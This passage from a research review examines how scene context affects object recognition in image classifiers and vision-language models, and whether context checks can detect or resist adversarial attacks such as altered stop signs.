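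Across several designs, the gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine categories. Finer labels may make a network rely more on the object, since it has to distinguish 116 kinds of dog, but they narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points. More photographs of the same categories hardly helped, and the rest remains unexplained.

The group also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found at least one that made the network choose the background's category. The most misleading insect background caused this error for 52% of the objects that weren't insects. Like the worst of 775 rotations and shifts, the 87.5% comes from many tries per object, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a typical new background. With random backgrounds, networks trained on the nine categories still classified 54%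 to 78% of objects correctly. But the objects are mostly large and easy to recognise, so by the probability rule almost no background should change the label.

The study also reports that networks need the background for about 35% of images. This is the share that a network classified correctly in the original photograph but not when the object was on a random background. The network may have needed the original background for some of these images, but in others a misleading new background or a badly cut outline may have caused the error. The 35% therefore probably overstates how often the original background is necessary.

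More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, yet they also lost less accuracy when the background was wrong, as one would hope if networks were learning to combine evidence from the object and the background properly. Training on random backgrounds is cruder. It raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered it on ordinary photographs, because the network no longer used backgrounds even when they would have helped.

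### ImageNet-OOC1k: from a near miss to a complete mismatch

ImageNet-9 classes backgrounds as either matching or mismatched, so a wolf against the snow from a husky photo and a wolf in a living room both count as mismatches. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) introduces ImageNet-OOC1k, a set of pictures built to test how accuracy changes as the mismatch grows.

They started with ImageNet photographs that had an exact outline of the object. They erased the object, had a program fill the hole, and checked every result by eye. This gave 1,137 empty scenes, of which 558 show nature, 533 show places such as roads, tables and rooms, and 46 fit neither group. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such programs because one that has learned from photographs might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. A visual check will catch an insect but may miss a subtler hint about the erased object.

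The objects come from a library of 12,321 cut-outs with 918 labels. For the main test, Bersch and colleagues chose 260 scenes and pasted up to four objects of every label into each, one object per picture, which made 953,862 pictures. They scaled each object so that its longer side was about half the width or height of the picture, and placed it at a random position.

To measure mismatch, they used the classifiers themselves. The last layer of a classifier stores a list of numbers for each label, and the label's score depends on how well this list lines up with the network's description of the image. If two labels have similar lists, the same images tend to score high on both. With uᵢ and uⱼ as the lists for labels i and j, the distance is

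D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖).

The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Bersch's group calculated it for ten networks, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. For every scene, they then ranked all the labels by their distance from the object that used to be there. For a scene that once contained a hen, other birds rank first.

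The researchers tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. Before mixing objects and scenes, they tested each separately. With objects on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds, accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. Some of this loss may come from cutting out the object, as in ImageNet-9, rather than from the missing scene. When the object was erased, six representative models still gave its label 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

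Even the wrong answers for empty scenes were often close. About a quarter were among the 25 labels nearest to the missing object's label, nearly nine times the share expected by chance. Others, such as "seashore" for an empty beach, accurately described what was left in the picture and counted as errors only because the erased object had a different label.

With both object and scene in the picture, all 35 models became less accurate as the distance grew. From the 25 nearest labels to the 25 furthest, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points, depending on the model, and by 14.5 on average. CLIP, which was trained with captions, showed the same pattern. The cut-outs that are harder to recognise aren't spread evenly over the distances. After Bersch's group allowed for this and for differences in size, position and scene, the average fall was 9.9 points, which is substantial for objects that fill half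 the width or height of the picture.

### What kind of distance matters

Using classifiers to define a distance and then testing classifiers with it could bias the result, so Bersch's group checked for this. The 21 models from families that hadn't contributed to the distance fell by 13.3 points on average, compared with 15.4 for the contributors. The group also built a second distance from three networks that had originally trained without labels, by adding a simple classifier to each. With this distance, the average fall was 12.0 points. The result therefore doesn't depend on testing a network with a distance it helped define.

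However, the title's claim that recognition declines steadily with "semantic distance" holds for distance measured by a classifier, but not for distance in meaning. When Bersch's group measured distance by counting steps on the WordNet tree, or by directly comparing example photographs of the two categories, accuracy first fell and then rose as distance increased. With distances based on CLIP's representations of the label names, accuracy for most models also rose again at the largest distances. The group hasn't tested whether people would rank the pairs in the same way.

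The decline doesn't occur in every scene either. Using five of the models, the group calculated how closely accuracy followed distance in each of the 260 scenes. In 184 scenes, accuracy tended to fall as objects became less related, and it fell strongly in 129 of them. In the other 76, it stayed level or rose, and it rose strongly in 25. Natural scenes mostly showed the decline, while many of the reversals were in places such as rooms and streets.

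At least two explanations are possible, but neither has been tested. The first is that many things can plausibly stand on a table, while few can plausibly float in the sea. This would explain why some indoor scenes show no effect, but not why accuracy would rise with distance. The second is that a near label competes strongly with the correct one. If a coffee pot replaces a teapot on a table, traces of "teapot" in the scene may be enough to change a close decision, but they would hardly matter if a bicycle replaced the teapot.

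### Found but lost

A classifier can fail on a misplaced object because it never detects the object or because it detects it but assigns another label. Bersch's group tried to separate these cases in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The network divides an image into 196 patches and adds one extra element, which collects information from all of them and is used to compute the final label. The researchers applied the same final scoring step to each patch separately to see what label it would get.

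An error counted as "found but lost" if at least 20 patches got exactly the right label but the picture as a whole got a wrong one. In a sample of 75,000 composite pictures, the network was right 57.2% of the time. Found-but-lost errors made up 14.1% of all pictures, or about a third of the mistakes. In 98.7% of these cases, the right label was among the network's top five, and it typically came second. In the remaining errors, the right label was in the top five only 37% of the time.

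A patch's label doesn't just reflect what that patch shows, because by the last layer each patch has exchanged information with all the others. When the network was clearly right, about 142 of the 196 patches had the object's label on average. The cut-outs covered only about a tenth of the picture, or some 20 patches, so most of the patches labelled "teapot" must have shown no teapot. In found-but-lost cases, the object's label spread to only about 54 patches.

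To test whether the right answers were recoverable, the researchers wrote a rule that replaces the network's first choice with its second. For each of the two labels, they found the patches that favoured it in the second-to-last block of layers and measured how far these lay, on average, from their common centre. A real object tends to produce a tight cluster, while support for a label suggested by the background is more scattered. The rule swaps the labels only if

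- the second label's patches are more tightly clustered by a set margin,
- the scores of the two labels are close, and
- the two labels aren't near neighbours, such as two breeds of terrier.

The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others but turned 456 right answers into wrong ones, for a net gain of 5.7 percentage points. A looser version gained 6.5 points but made more than three times as many right answers wrong. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same pictures they used to measure the gain, so 5.7 points is likely an overestimate. The same thresholds produced much smaller gains for four other transformers.

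| Network | Accuracy before | Found-but-lost errors, share of all pictures | Net gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 57.2% | 14.1% | 5.7 points |
| ViT-RelPos-B/16 | 51.9% | 14.9% | 1.9 points |
| DeiT-B/16 | 52.5% | 8.3% | 1.9 points |
| ViT-L/16 | 58.7% | 8.2% | 1.1 points |
| ViT-S/16 | 46.3% | 5.7% | 0.9 points |

ViT-RelPos-B/16 has no collecting element and averages its patches instead, yet it had the largest share of found-but-lost errors. The problem therefore isn't specific to one way of combining patches.

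This is good evidence that transformers sometimes output the wrong label even when the right one is available. But it doesn't explain most of the decline in accuracy with distance. As scenes became less related to the object, found-but-lost errors increased only modestly, and most of the lost accuracy came from pictures in which few patches had the object's label. An unsuitable scene seems to reduce accuracy mainly at an earlier stage, by keeping the object's label from emerging.

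### Vision-language models

Several recent studies have tested whether models that answer in words handle context better. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, used an image generator to replace one object in each of 1,862 photographs with others of similar size that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. In one example, a large ham replaces a laptop on an office desk. They then gave six models the object's coordinates and asked them to name it.

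On average, the models correctly named about 80% of the original objects, about 50% of replacements that fitted the scene well, and about 40% of those that fitted moderately or badly. A poor fit can therefore explain only about 10 points of the drop, because even replacements that fitted well scored 30 points below the originals. Image generation doesn't explain those 30 points, since accuracy stayed at about 80% when the generator replaced a laptop with another laptop. The new objects were probably harder to name, or had names that the scoring method was less likely to accept.

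The group also covered either the object or its surroundings with noise. With moderate noise on the object, the models still named about half of the original objects but almost none of the replacements. Relying on the scene makes sense when the object is hard to see, but it only helps if the object fits the scene, as a laptop on a desk does and a ham in its place does not. Noise on the surroundings helped the models name objects that didn't fit, and more noise helped more. But moderate noise there also helped with objects that did fit, so not all of the improvement comes from removing a misleading scene. A clear patch in a noisy picture also shows the model which object to name.

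In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked models yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. Context can lead a model to miss an object that is present or report one that is absent. For example, GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field where there was none. In a first test, the researchers took 50 easy questions and kept the pictures and correct answers, but asked about different objects that were either present but unexpected or absent but expected. Four models' scores fell from between 96 and 100 to between 58 and 61, where guessing would score about 50.

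Li's group attribute this collapse entirely to context, since the pictures were the same. But the objects differed, and an unexpected object may also be smaller or partly hidden. Their larger test, ORIC-Bench, has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs and makes it possible to check this. To find unexpected objects, the group gave GPT-5 a list of the larger objects in a picture and asked which of the smaller ones would be unexpected there. They used CLIP to find absent objects that a model might wrongly report as present. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6, the best result among the 18 vision-language models in the study, and GPT-5 scored 78.6.

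GPT-5 detected large objects more often than small ones. It detected 84% of the large objects and 68% of the small ones in ORIC-Bench, compared with 94% and 78% on an older test with more ordinary questions. At both sizes, the detection rate was therefore about 10 points lower for ORIC-Bench's unexpected objects, which is a much smaller drop than in the 50-question test and close to the effect in COOCo.

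The group then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions of the same kind, which raised its score to 82.8. Its accuracy at rejecting absent objects rose from 84.7% to 89.8%, but its accuracy at detecting unexpected objects rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%. Teaching a model not to report an absent object that fits the scene, such as a ball on a baseball field, is apparently easier than teaching it to detect an object that doesn't fit, such as a train in an office.

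Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, found that scene context lowered one model's accuracy and raised that of another model of similar size. They showed each model an object in its full scene or on a plain grey background and asked it to choose the object's name from eight options. LLaVA 1.5-13B was right 62% of the time with the scene and 71% without it, while InternVL3.5-14B was right 91% with the scene and 76% without it.

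The choice of the eight options makes LLaVA's result more surprising. The pictures came from eight kinds of scene, such as kitchens, bedrooms and forests, and each of the seven wrong options was typical of a different one of the other seven kinds. A model that recognised a kitchen could often find the answer by picking the only object that belonged there. LLaVA named the scene correctly for 96% of the full pictures, but it still chose the right object less often than when it saw no scene. InternVL recognised scenes equally well (97%), and much of its 15-point gain may come from this hint. The gain would probably be smaller if the wrong options were typical of the same kind of scene as the right one.

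### Too little context, too much, or badly combined?

Image classifiers can often guess an object's label, or a closely related one, from a scene that no longer contains the object, and they lose accuracy when the scene is missing or unsuitable. It is therefore wrong to say that classifiers in general under-use context. That description is more accurate for very small objects, where people gained nearly twice as much from the scene as CATNet did, and for LLaVA, which recognised the scene but didn't benefit from it.

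For large objects, it is closer to the truth to say that classifiers over-use the scene. The objects in ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-OOC1k are usually big enough for a person to name easily, and the wrong background still changes many of the classifiers' labels. But these tests exaggerate how much the over-use matters in practice, because they pair objects with scenes at random. Scenes are informative in ordinary photographs, and the network that learned to ignore them became less accurate.

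The description "badly combined" fits the most evidence. A good system would rely on the scene when the object is unclear and nearly ignore it when the object is clear. People come fairly close to this. The models in COOCo fell back on the scene when noise covered the object, but they were also somewhat worse at naming clearly visible objects that didn't fit the scene. The LLaVA results and the found-but-lost errors show that a model can have useful evidence and still give the wrong answer. More accurate classifiers in ImageNet-9 used backgrounds better and were less easily misled by them, so the weighting may improve as models do. However, the vision-language models in these studies are all older than the leading models of late 2026.

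Researchers could test this more directly by measuring a model's probabilities for the object alone and for the empty scene, combining them with the probability rule, and comparing the result with the model's answer to the full picture. If the combined result were more accurate than the model's answer, the model would be combining its evidence badly. If both made the same mistakes, the model would more likely be failing to recognise the object well enough even when it is shown alone.

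## Whether the scene can make recognition harder to fool

Classifiers already use the scene, but often badly, so a method that used it better might be harder to fool. For example, a small change to a photograph of a cow in a field might make a classifier label it "boat". The field is still in the picture, and boats are rare in fields. A system that compared the label with the field could correct the mistake or at least flag it.

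### The case for context and the objections to it

Scene context could make recognition harder to fool, mainly because people who tamper with an object seldom control its surroundings. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020; a different Li from the one behind ORIC) gives the example of a stop sign with stickers that make a network classify it as a speed limit sign. The stickers leave the surroundings unchanged, and stop signs tend to stand near stop lines, zebra crossings and street nameplates, while speed limit signs mostly don't.

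Scene context doesn't help against someone who alters the image file, because they can change any pixel in it. ADef can move pixels anywhere in the picture, and a one-pixel camera shift moves the whole scene along with the object. Still, an attacker has a harder job if they must also keep the system's other answers consistent with the changed label.

Scene evidence is also spread over many regions and objects, so damage to one part should matter less. Sun, Ozay and Okatani (2017) provide some support for this in *Improving Robustness of Feature Representations to Image Deformations using Powered Convolution*. They trained the same type of convolutional network on ImageNet and on Places2, a collection of photographs labelled by scene, then altered test photographs that the networks had classified correctly. When they covered parts of the photographs with patches from other pictures, the ImageNet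 network got 15.3% wrong and the Places2 network got 9.7% wrong. When they blacked out the areas that had contributed most to the answer, the error rates were 17.5% for ImageNet and 14.2% for Places2.

A geometric change affects all the scattered evidence at once, and the scene network handled such changes no better than the object network. Random rotations of up to 15 degrees caused errors on 16.8% of scene photographs and 9.2% of object photographs. Changes of perspective caused errors on 13.6% and 13.0%, respectively. On unaltered photographs, the scene network was right only about 51% of the time, compared with 63% for the object network, so more of its correct answers may have been near ties. Sun and colleagues chose these changes at random and didn't search for harmful ones, so the figures don't show how well a scene network would withstand ADef.

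An attacker who searches for harmful pixel changes can also fool a scene network, though it may take slightly more effort than fooling an object network. In *ALA*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022) attacked one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and another trained on Places365, which has 365 scene labels. A standard attack that could change each pixel value by at most 2/255 succeeded on 92.9% of the object images and 78.4% of the scene images. A longer attack without that fixed limit succeeded on 100% of both.

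The system may be harder to fool if the attacker doesn't know which scene network it uses. When Huang and colleagues tried the images from the first attack on two other scene networks, the success rate fell below 10%. Images from the longer attack still succeeded 40% of the time on one network and 29% on the other.

Context may also make a classifier harder to fool because a false label has to fit the scene. An attacker who wants an object in a field labeled "boat" may fail because boats don't fit there, but an attacker who will accept any wrong label can choose one that fits, such as "horse".

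### Multiplying the odds

We can estimate how much protection the scene offers by multiplying the odds from the scene by the odds from the object's appearance. This assumes that the two give independent evidence once the label is known, and that the alteration changes only the evidence from the object. The numbers below are invented.

| Object in the field | Evidence from the object | Evidence from the field | Combined result |
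|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, altered towards "boat" | 15 to 1 for boat | 50 to 1 for cow | Cow, by 3.3 to 1 |
| Cow, altered towards "horse" | 15 to 1 for horse | Neutral | Horse, by 15 to 1 |
| Real boat | 20 to 1 for boat | 50 to 1 for cow | Cow, by 2.5 to 1 |

In the top row, the field favors "cow" by 50 to 1 and the altered object favors "boat" by 15 to 1, so "cow" wins by about 3.3 to 1. If the alteration also weakened the evidence from the field to 10 to 1, "boat" would win by 1.5 to 1. The correction therefore depends on the attack leaving the scene evidence largely intact, which is plausible for a sticker but much less so for an altered file.

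The field can't help correct the label when a cow is misclassified as a "horse", because the two animals are about equally likely to appear in a field. Such errors are probably more common for untargeted changes, since Ozbulak and colleagues found that an animal's new label is usually another animal of the same broad group.

In the bottom row, the rule labels a boat in a field as a cow, even though the picture is unaltered. As with the blurry hydrant in the kitchen, this is a reasonable guess if the odds are accurate, and "boat" would easily outscore "cow" if the boat were large and sharp.

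But a strong attack can produce strong evidence for the wrong label. Networks have labelled even abstract patterns with more than 99% confidence, which corresponds to odds of more than 99 to 1. If the field favours cow over boat by 50 to 1, the object evidence must favour boat by more than 50 to 1 to produce the label "boat", whether the object is a real boat or an altered cow. Giving the scene more weight therefore makes the attack harder but causes more mistakes about real objects in unusual places.

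Counting the same evidence several times would make those mistakes worse. Suppose a fence, a hay bale and a tractor each favour "cow" by 4 to 1. If they were independent, they would together favour it by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. But if each one only shows that the picture was taken on a farm, the total should be closer to 4 to 1.

A system can avoid some of this by raising an alarm instead of choosing a label when the object and scene disagree strongly. Someone would then take a second look at both a boat on a farm and the altered cow.

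### Checking each region against its surroundings

Li's group built an alarm of this kind for Faster R-CNN, an object detector that works in two stages. The detector first proposes regions of the picture that may contain objects, then labels each region. The group considered attacks that make it mislabel an object, miss one or report one that isn't there. Their system, SCEME, checks the labels as follows:

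1. It connects every proposed region to every other region and to a summary of the whole scene.
2. It updates each region's features using information from these connections. Other regions may show the same object, a different object or background.
3. It records the region's original features together with four lists of numbers that describe how the surroundings changed them. The group call this record a context profile.
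4. It passes the profile to an auto-encoder for the label that the detector chose. An auto-encoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Each one has trained only on profiles of a single category, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar profiles badly.
5. If the difference between the original profile and the rebuilt one exceeds a threshold, the system flags the region.

For the altered stop sign, the system would use the auto-encoder for speed limit signs. That auto-encoder has rarely or never had to reconstruct a profile containing a stop line and a zebra crossing, so its error should be large.

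Li and colleagues tested the system on two collections of everyday photographs. PASCAL VOC has 20 categories and an average of 2.3 objects per picture. MS COCO has 80 categories and an average of 7.7 objects per picture, but they trained auto-encoders for only the 11 categories with the most examples. They confined each alteration to one object or one area of background, and added the stickers digitally. The table gives the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that an altered region gets a higher error than an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

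| Attack | VOC, full profile | VOC, region's features only | COCO, full profile | COCO, region's features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes, wrong label | 0.938 | 0.866 | 0.959 | 0.901 |
| Pixel changes, object missed | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Pixel changes, object invented | 0.869 | 0.828 | 0.886 | 0.810 |
| Stickers, wrong label | 0.973 | 0.947 | 0.989 | 0.972 |
| Stickers, object missed | 0.976 | 0.964 | 0.968 | 0.954 |
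| Stickers, object invented | 0.970 | 0.927 | 0.989 | 0.971 |

The full system scored above 0.95 in nine of the twelve tests. Feature squeezing, an established method that ignores context, simplifies the picture's colours, smooths the picture and checks whether the classifier's label changes. It scored between 0.54 and 0.78.

However, most of SCEME's advantage remains without the explicit context. Auto-encoders that received only the region's own features scored between 0.81 and 0.98, and adding the rest of the profile raised scores by at most 0.08. The region's features already include some context, because in a deep network they depend on a large part of the picture. But the scores are probably also high because an altered stop sign's features don't closely resemble those of a real speed limit sign, whatever surrounds it.

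Explicit context helped more when false alarms had to be rare. A separate test used 1,000 altered stop signs that had all fooled the detector. With the threshold set so that the system wrongly flagged only 0.1% of unaltered regions, it caught 54% of the altered signs using the full profile and 33% using the region's features alone. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught 93% and 91%, respectively.

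Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% may be too high, because it applies to each region and a picture can have many. With 100 regions and independent errors, about one ordinary picture in ten would trigger an alarm. The system can also flag the wrong object. In one example, an attack made the detector mislabel a horse, and the system flagged an unaltered person in the same picture because the false label had changed that person's context.

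### Checking only the list of objects

SCEME depends on the internal features of Faster R-CNN, so it must be retrained for each new detector. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), by largely the same group, describes a check that needs only the detector's final output. The check turns the picture into a sentence and uses a language model, SCENE-BERT, to test whether the words belong together.

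The check divides the picture into a grid of three by three cells. Each detected object becomes one word, made up of its category and its cell, such as "bus, centre". The 20 categories of PASCAL VOC therefore give 20 × 9 = 180 possible words. During training, the model learns to fill in words that the program has hidden from sentences about ordinary pictures. To check a new picture, the program hides one object at a time and reads off the probability that the model gives to the detector's word, based on all the others. The picture's score is the lowest of these:

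consistency score = smallest P(object i | all other objects), over all objects i.

A single object that doesn't fit the scene is therefore enough to trigger an alarm. Checking location as well as category improved detection of all three kinds of attack.

In this test, the attacker could change every pixel by up to 10, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Yin's group made 10,000 altered images for nearly every combination of dataset and attack. For wrong labels and invented objects, the AUC was between 0.84 and 0.90 with two different detectors. So being able to change every pixel doesn't automatically defeat a context check, at least when the attacker ignores the other objects.

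Missing objects were much harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.74 on VOC and 0.55 on COCO. A COCO picture contains so many objects that removing one usually leaves an ordinary list. The check also can't work on a picture with only one object, and the group excluded such pictures. Most ImageNet photographs are close to that case, so the results may have little bearing on ordinary image classification.

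SCENE-BERT detected attacks that caused a bird to be labelled as a boat and a horse as a dining table. It misses a bus labelled as a car, because cars appear in the same places as buses. Yin and colleagues argue that mistakes that fit the scene do less harm, because a vehicle that mislabels a bus as a car is unlikely to drive into it. That seems right for buses, but a 30 speed limit sign misread as 80 may fit the road just as well and could be dangerous.

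Attackers have also defeated context checks. This isn't surprising, since attacks adapted to a particular defence routinely break it if it has no mathematical guarantee, according to *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026).

### Combining an object network with a scene network

A classifier can use the scene to choose a better label instead of raising an alarm. *Contextual Fusion For Adversarial Robustness* (Akumalla, Haney and Bazhenov, 2020) combines two ResNet-18 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365. Each network turns the picture into 512 numbers. A final layer takes all 1,024 and learns how much weight to give each one.

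The combined classifier was tested on 7,500 MS COCO photographs from 24 categories, all with a main object that filled at most half the picture. When only the object was blurred, the combined classifier beat the object network at every level of blur. At a moderate level, it gained 10 percentage points when the possible labels came from different groups, such as dogs, aeroplanes and toilets, but only 5 when they came from the same group, such as dogs, horses and sheep. This fits the odds calculation, since a living room helps to rule out an aeroplane but not a cat.

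The group also changed every pixel by a small amount ε, up or down, whichever raised the object network's loss. As ε grew, the object network's accuracy fell quickly to chance. The scene network's accuracy fell much more slowly, and the combination's accuracy was in between. On unaltered pictures, the combination was as accurate as the object network alone.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against the combined object and scene networks almost as often as against the object network alone. These small pictures contain little background, and a classifier using only the scene features reached about 60% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 85% for the object network. The final layer therefore relied mostly on the object features.

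To make the classifier rely more on the scene, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × (sum of the squared weights on the object features).

A larger α penalizes use of the object features more heavily. At α = 10, the highest setting tested, the combined classifier was almost as resistant to attack as the scene network and still did well on unaltered COCO pictures. It beat adversarial training at every attack strength.

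That comparison greatly favours the combined classifier. The researchers calculated the pixel changes from the object network alone, and they increased the weight of the scene knowing that the attack didn't target it. An attacker who knew about both networks could calculate changes that mislead both. The attack also took only one step, while those that Huang and colleagues used on scene networks took many. Akumalla and colleagues show that scene features can still be useful after an attack that ignores them.

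### Training data for misplaced objects

It is hard to train a model to recognise misplaced objects because photographs of them are rare. Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) made their own pictures for *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*. They used an image generator to replace one object in each of a set of COCO photographs with something from a randomly chosen category. They allowed up to three attempts to produce an object that an object detector could recognise. The resulting collection, COinCO, has 97,722 pictures.

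Three large vision-language models then assessed whether each new object had a plausible location and size and could appear alongside the other objects. An object that failed any of these tests counted as out of context. The three models gave the same label to 73,929 pictures, 64,879 of them out of context and 9,050 in context. People who checked 1,000 of these labels agreed with 95.1% of them.

Yang's group used the judgements to train three smaller models, one for each criterion. On new COinCO pictures, accuracy rose from 55% to 66% for size, from 68% to 75% for location and from 76% to 80% for co-occurrence. They also tested the models on ordinary COCO photographs, where they assumed that everything was in context. The size model classified 83.2% of the objects as in context, the location model 91.4% and the co-occurrence model 87.0%. A system that flagged an object whenever any of the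 three models classified it as out of context would therefore wrongly flag between 17% and 38% of ordinary objects, depending on how much the models' errors overlap, which is far too many for most uses.

Yang and colleagues also used the collection to test how precisely a scene identifies a missing object. They trained a model to guess what had originally been in a marked region of a picture. It named the exact category 16.3% of the time, compared with 1.25% by chance, and the right broad group 35.1% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance. So in about 19% of cases it got the group right but chose the wrong member. In one example, it gave horse and zebra a probability of 5.0% each, giraffe 4.9% and elephant 4.4%. With probabilities this close, the scene couldn't correct a label that had changed from one of these animals to another.

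COinCO's misplaced objects are visibly out of place, like a cow in a kitchen, whereas an adversarially altered cow in a field still looks like an ordinary cow in a field. A model trained on COinCO might therefore find nothing wrong with the altered picture. To catch the attack, the model would have to check whether the classifier's answer, "boat", fits the field, rather than whether anything in the picture looks odd. The data could be useful for training such a check, but Yang's group used it to find objects that a generator had inserted. When they increased the suspicion scores in regions that a vision-language model flagged as out of place, existing detectors of faked images improved without retraining.

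### Vision-language models as checkers

A vision-language model seems well suited to this check because it can answer a plain question such as whether a boat is likely in a given field. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use such models to defend against altered images, but the checks they describe don't test whether an object is likely in its scene.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, measure how strongly an image matches a large set of general descriptions. Their detector looks for unusual patterns in these scores and for scores that shift when the image changes slightly. It was fairly effective against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Lag, RAG*, search a database for known adversarial patches that resemble parts of the new image, show them to a vision-language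 model, and ask it whether the image contains an attack. Gemini 2.0 answered correctly up to 98% of the time. Because the method relies on known attacks, a patch unlike any in the database might be harder to catch.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes using a vision-language model to train smaller sign classifiers. The researchers stuck two paper bars on a speed limit sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 tests, and the same four designs trained with the new method did so in 12. Sixteen tests is a small sample, and the result doesn't show that the improvement came from the road around the sign.

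Comparing the outputs of two models that do different jobs can also reveal an attack. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a road test in which a car approached a printed stop sign designed to fool an object detector. At 25 and 20 metres, the detector missed the sign, but a second model, which traces the outlines of objects, still found it, and this disagreement exposed the attack. The sign's designers had targeted only the detector. Like the fusion of object and scene networks, this check depends on the attacker targeting only one of the two models.

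A vision-language model that compared labels with scenes would also have weaknesses. Vashagh and Razavi-Far point out that altered images can change these models' answers while their confidence looks normal. The models are also worse at naming objects that don't fit the scene, like the ham on the office desk, so they might overrule a correct label for a real boat in a field.

### A scene hint from outside the picture

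*EyeQ* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), an experiment without any attacks, gives an idea of how much a reliable hint about the scene could help. The researchers photographed people's eyes with a phone camera and asked vision-language models what was reflected in them. The reflections are dark and distorted, and typically only 150 to 300 pixels across. Ten people took part in an office, in a kitchen and on a university campus, and the researchers listed 12 objects to find in each place.

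Without a hint about the scene, Gemini 3 Flash correctly reported listed objects 286 times and made 433 false reports. When the instructions included one true sentence about the scene, such as "The user is in a kitchen", it made 426 correct reports and 210 false ones on the same images. Its F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of objects found, rose from 0.230 to 0.358.

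The hint seems to have helped mainly with unclear shapes. Without it, the model reported a monitor in 86% of trials in the kitchen, often because of a bright window or an open fridge. With the hint, this fell to 2%, while correct reports of the tap rose from 2% to 56%. The model never reported the fork, the pot or the spatula, with or without the hint, so it apparently wasn't just listing what kitchens usually contain. But some of its remaining mistakes suited the room. A context check would not catch the microwave, for example, which the model reported eight times when the image contained no sign of one.

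The same experiment shows that a wrong scene guess can lead to further errors. Without a hint, the model mistook the kitchen for an office in 62% of trials. It built up its description over several rounds and passed only text from one round to the next, so it couldn't check an early mistake against the earlier images. After mistaking a window for a monitor, it was more likely to conclude that the room was an office and then to report desks and keyboards. An attack that changed the scene guess could spread errors through such a system in the same way.

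In this study the researchers supplied the hint, and it was always true. Lee and colleagues suggest that a phone could infer a similar hint from its location, the time, movement or sound. Such a hint would have a defensive advantage over anything a network infers from the background, because changing the photograph's pixels wouldn't change the hint. An attacker would have to tamper with another sensor as well, or choose a false label that suits the place.
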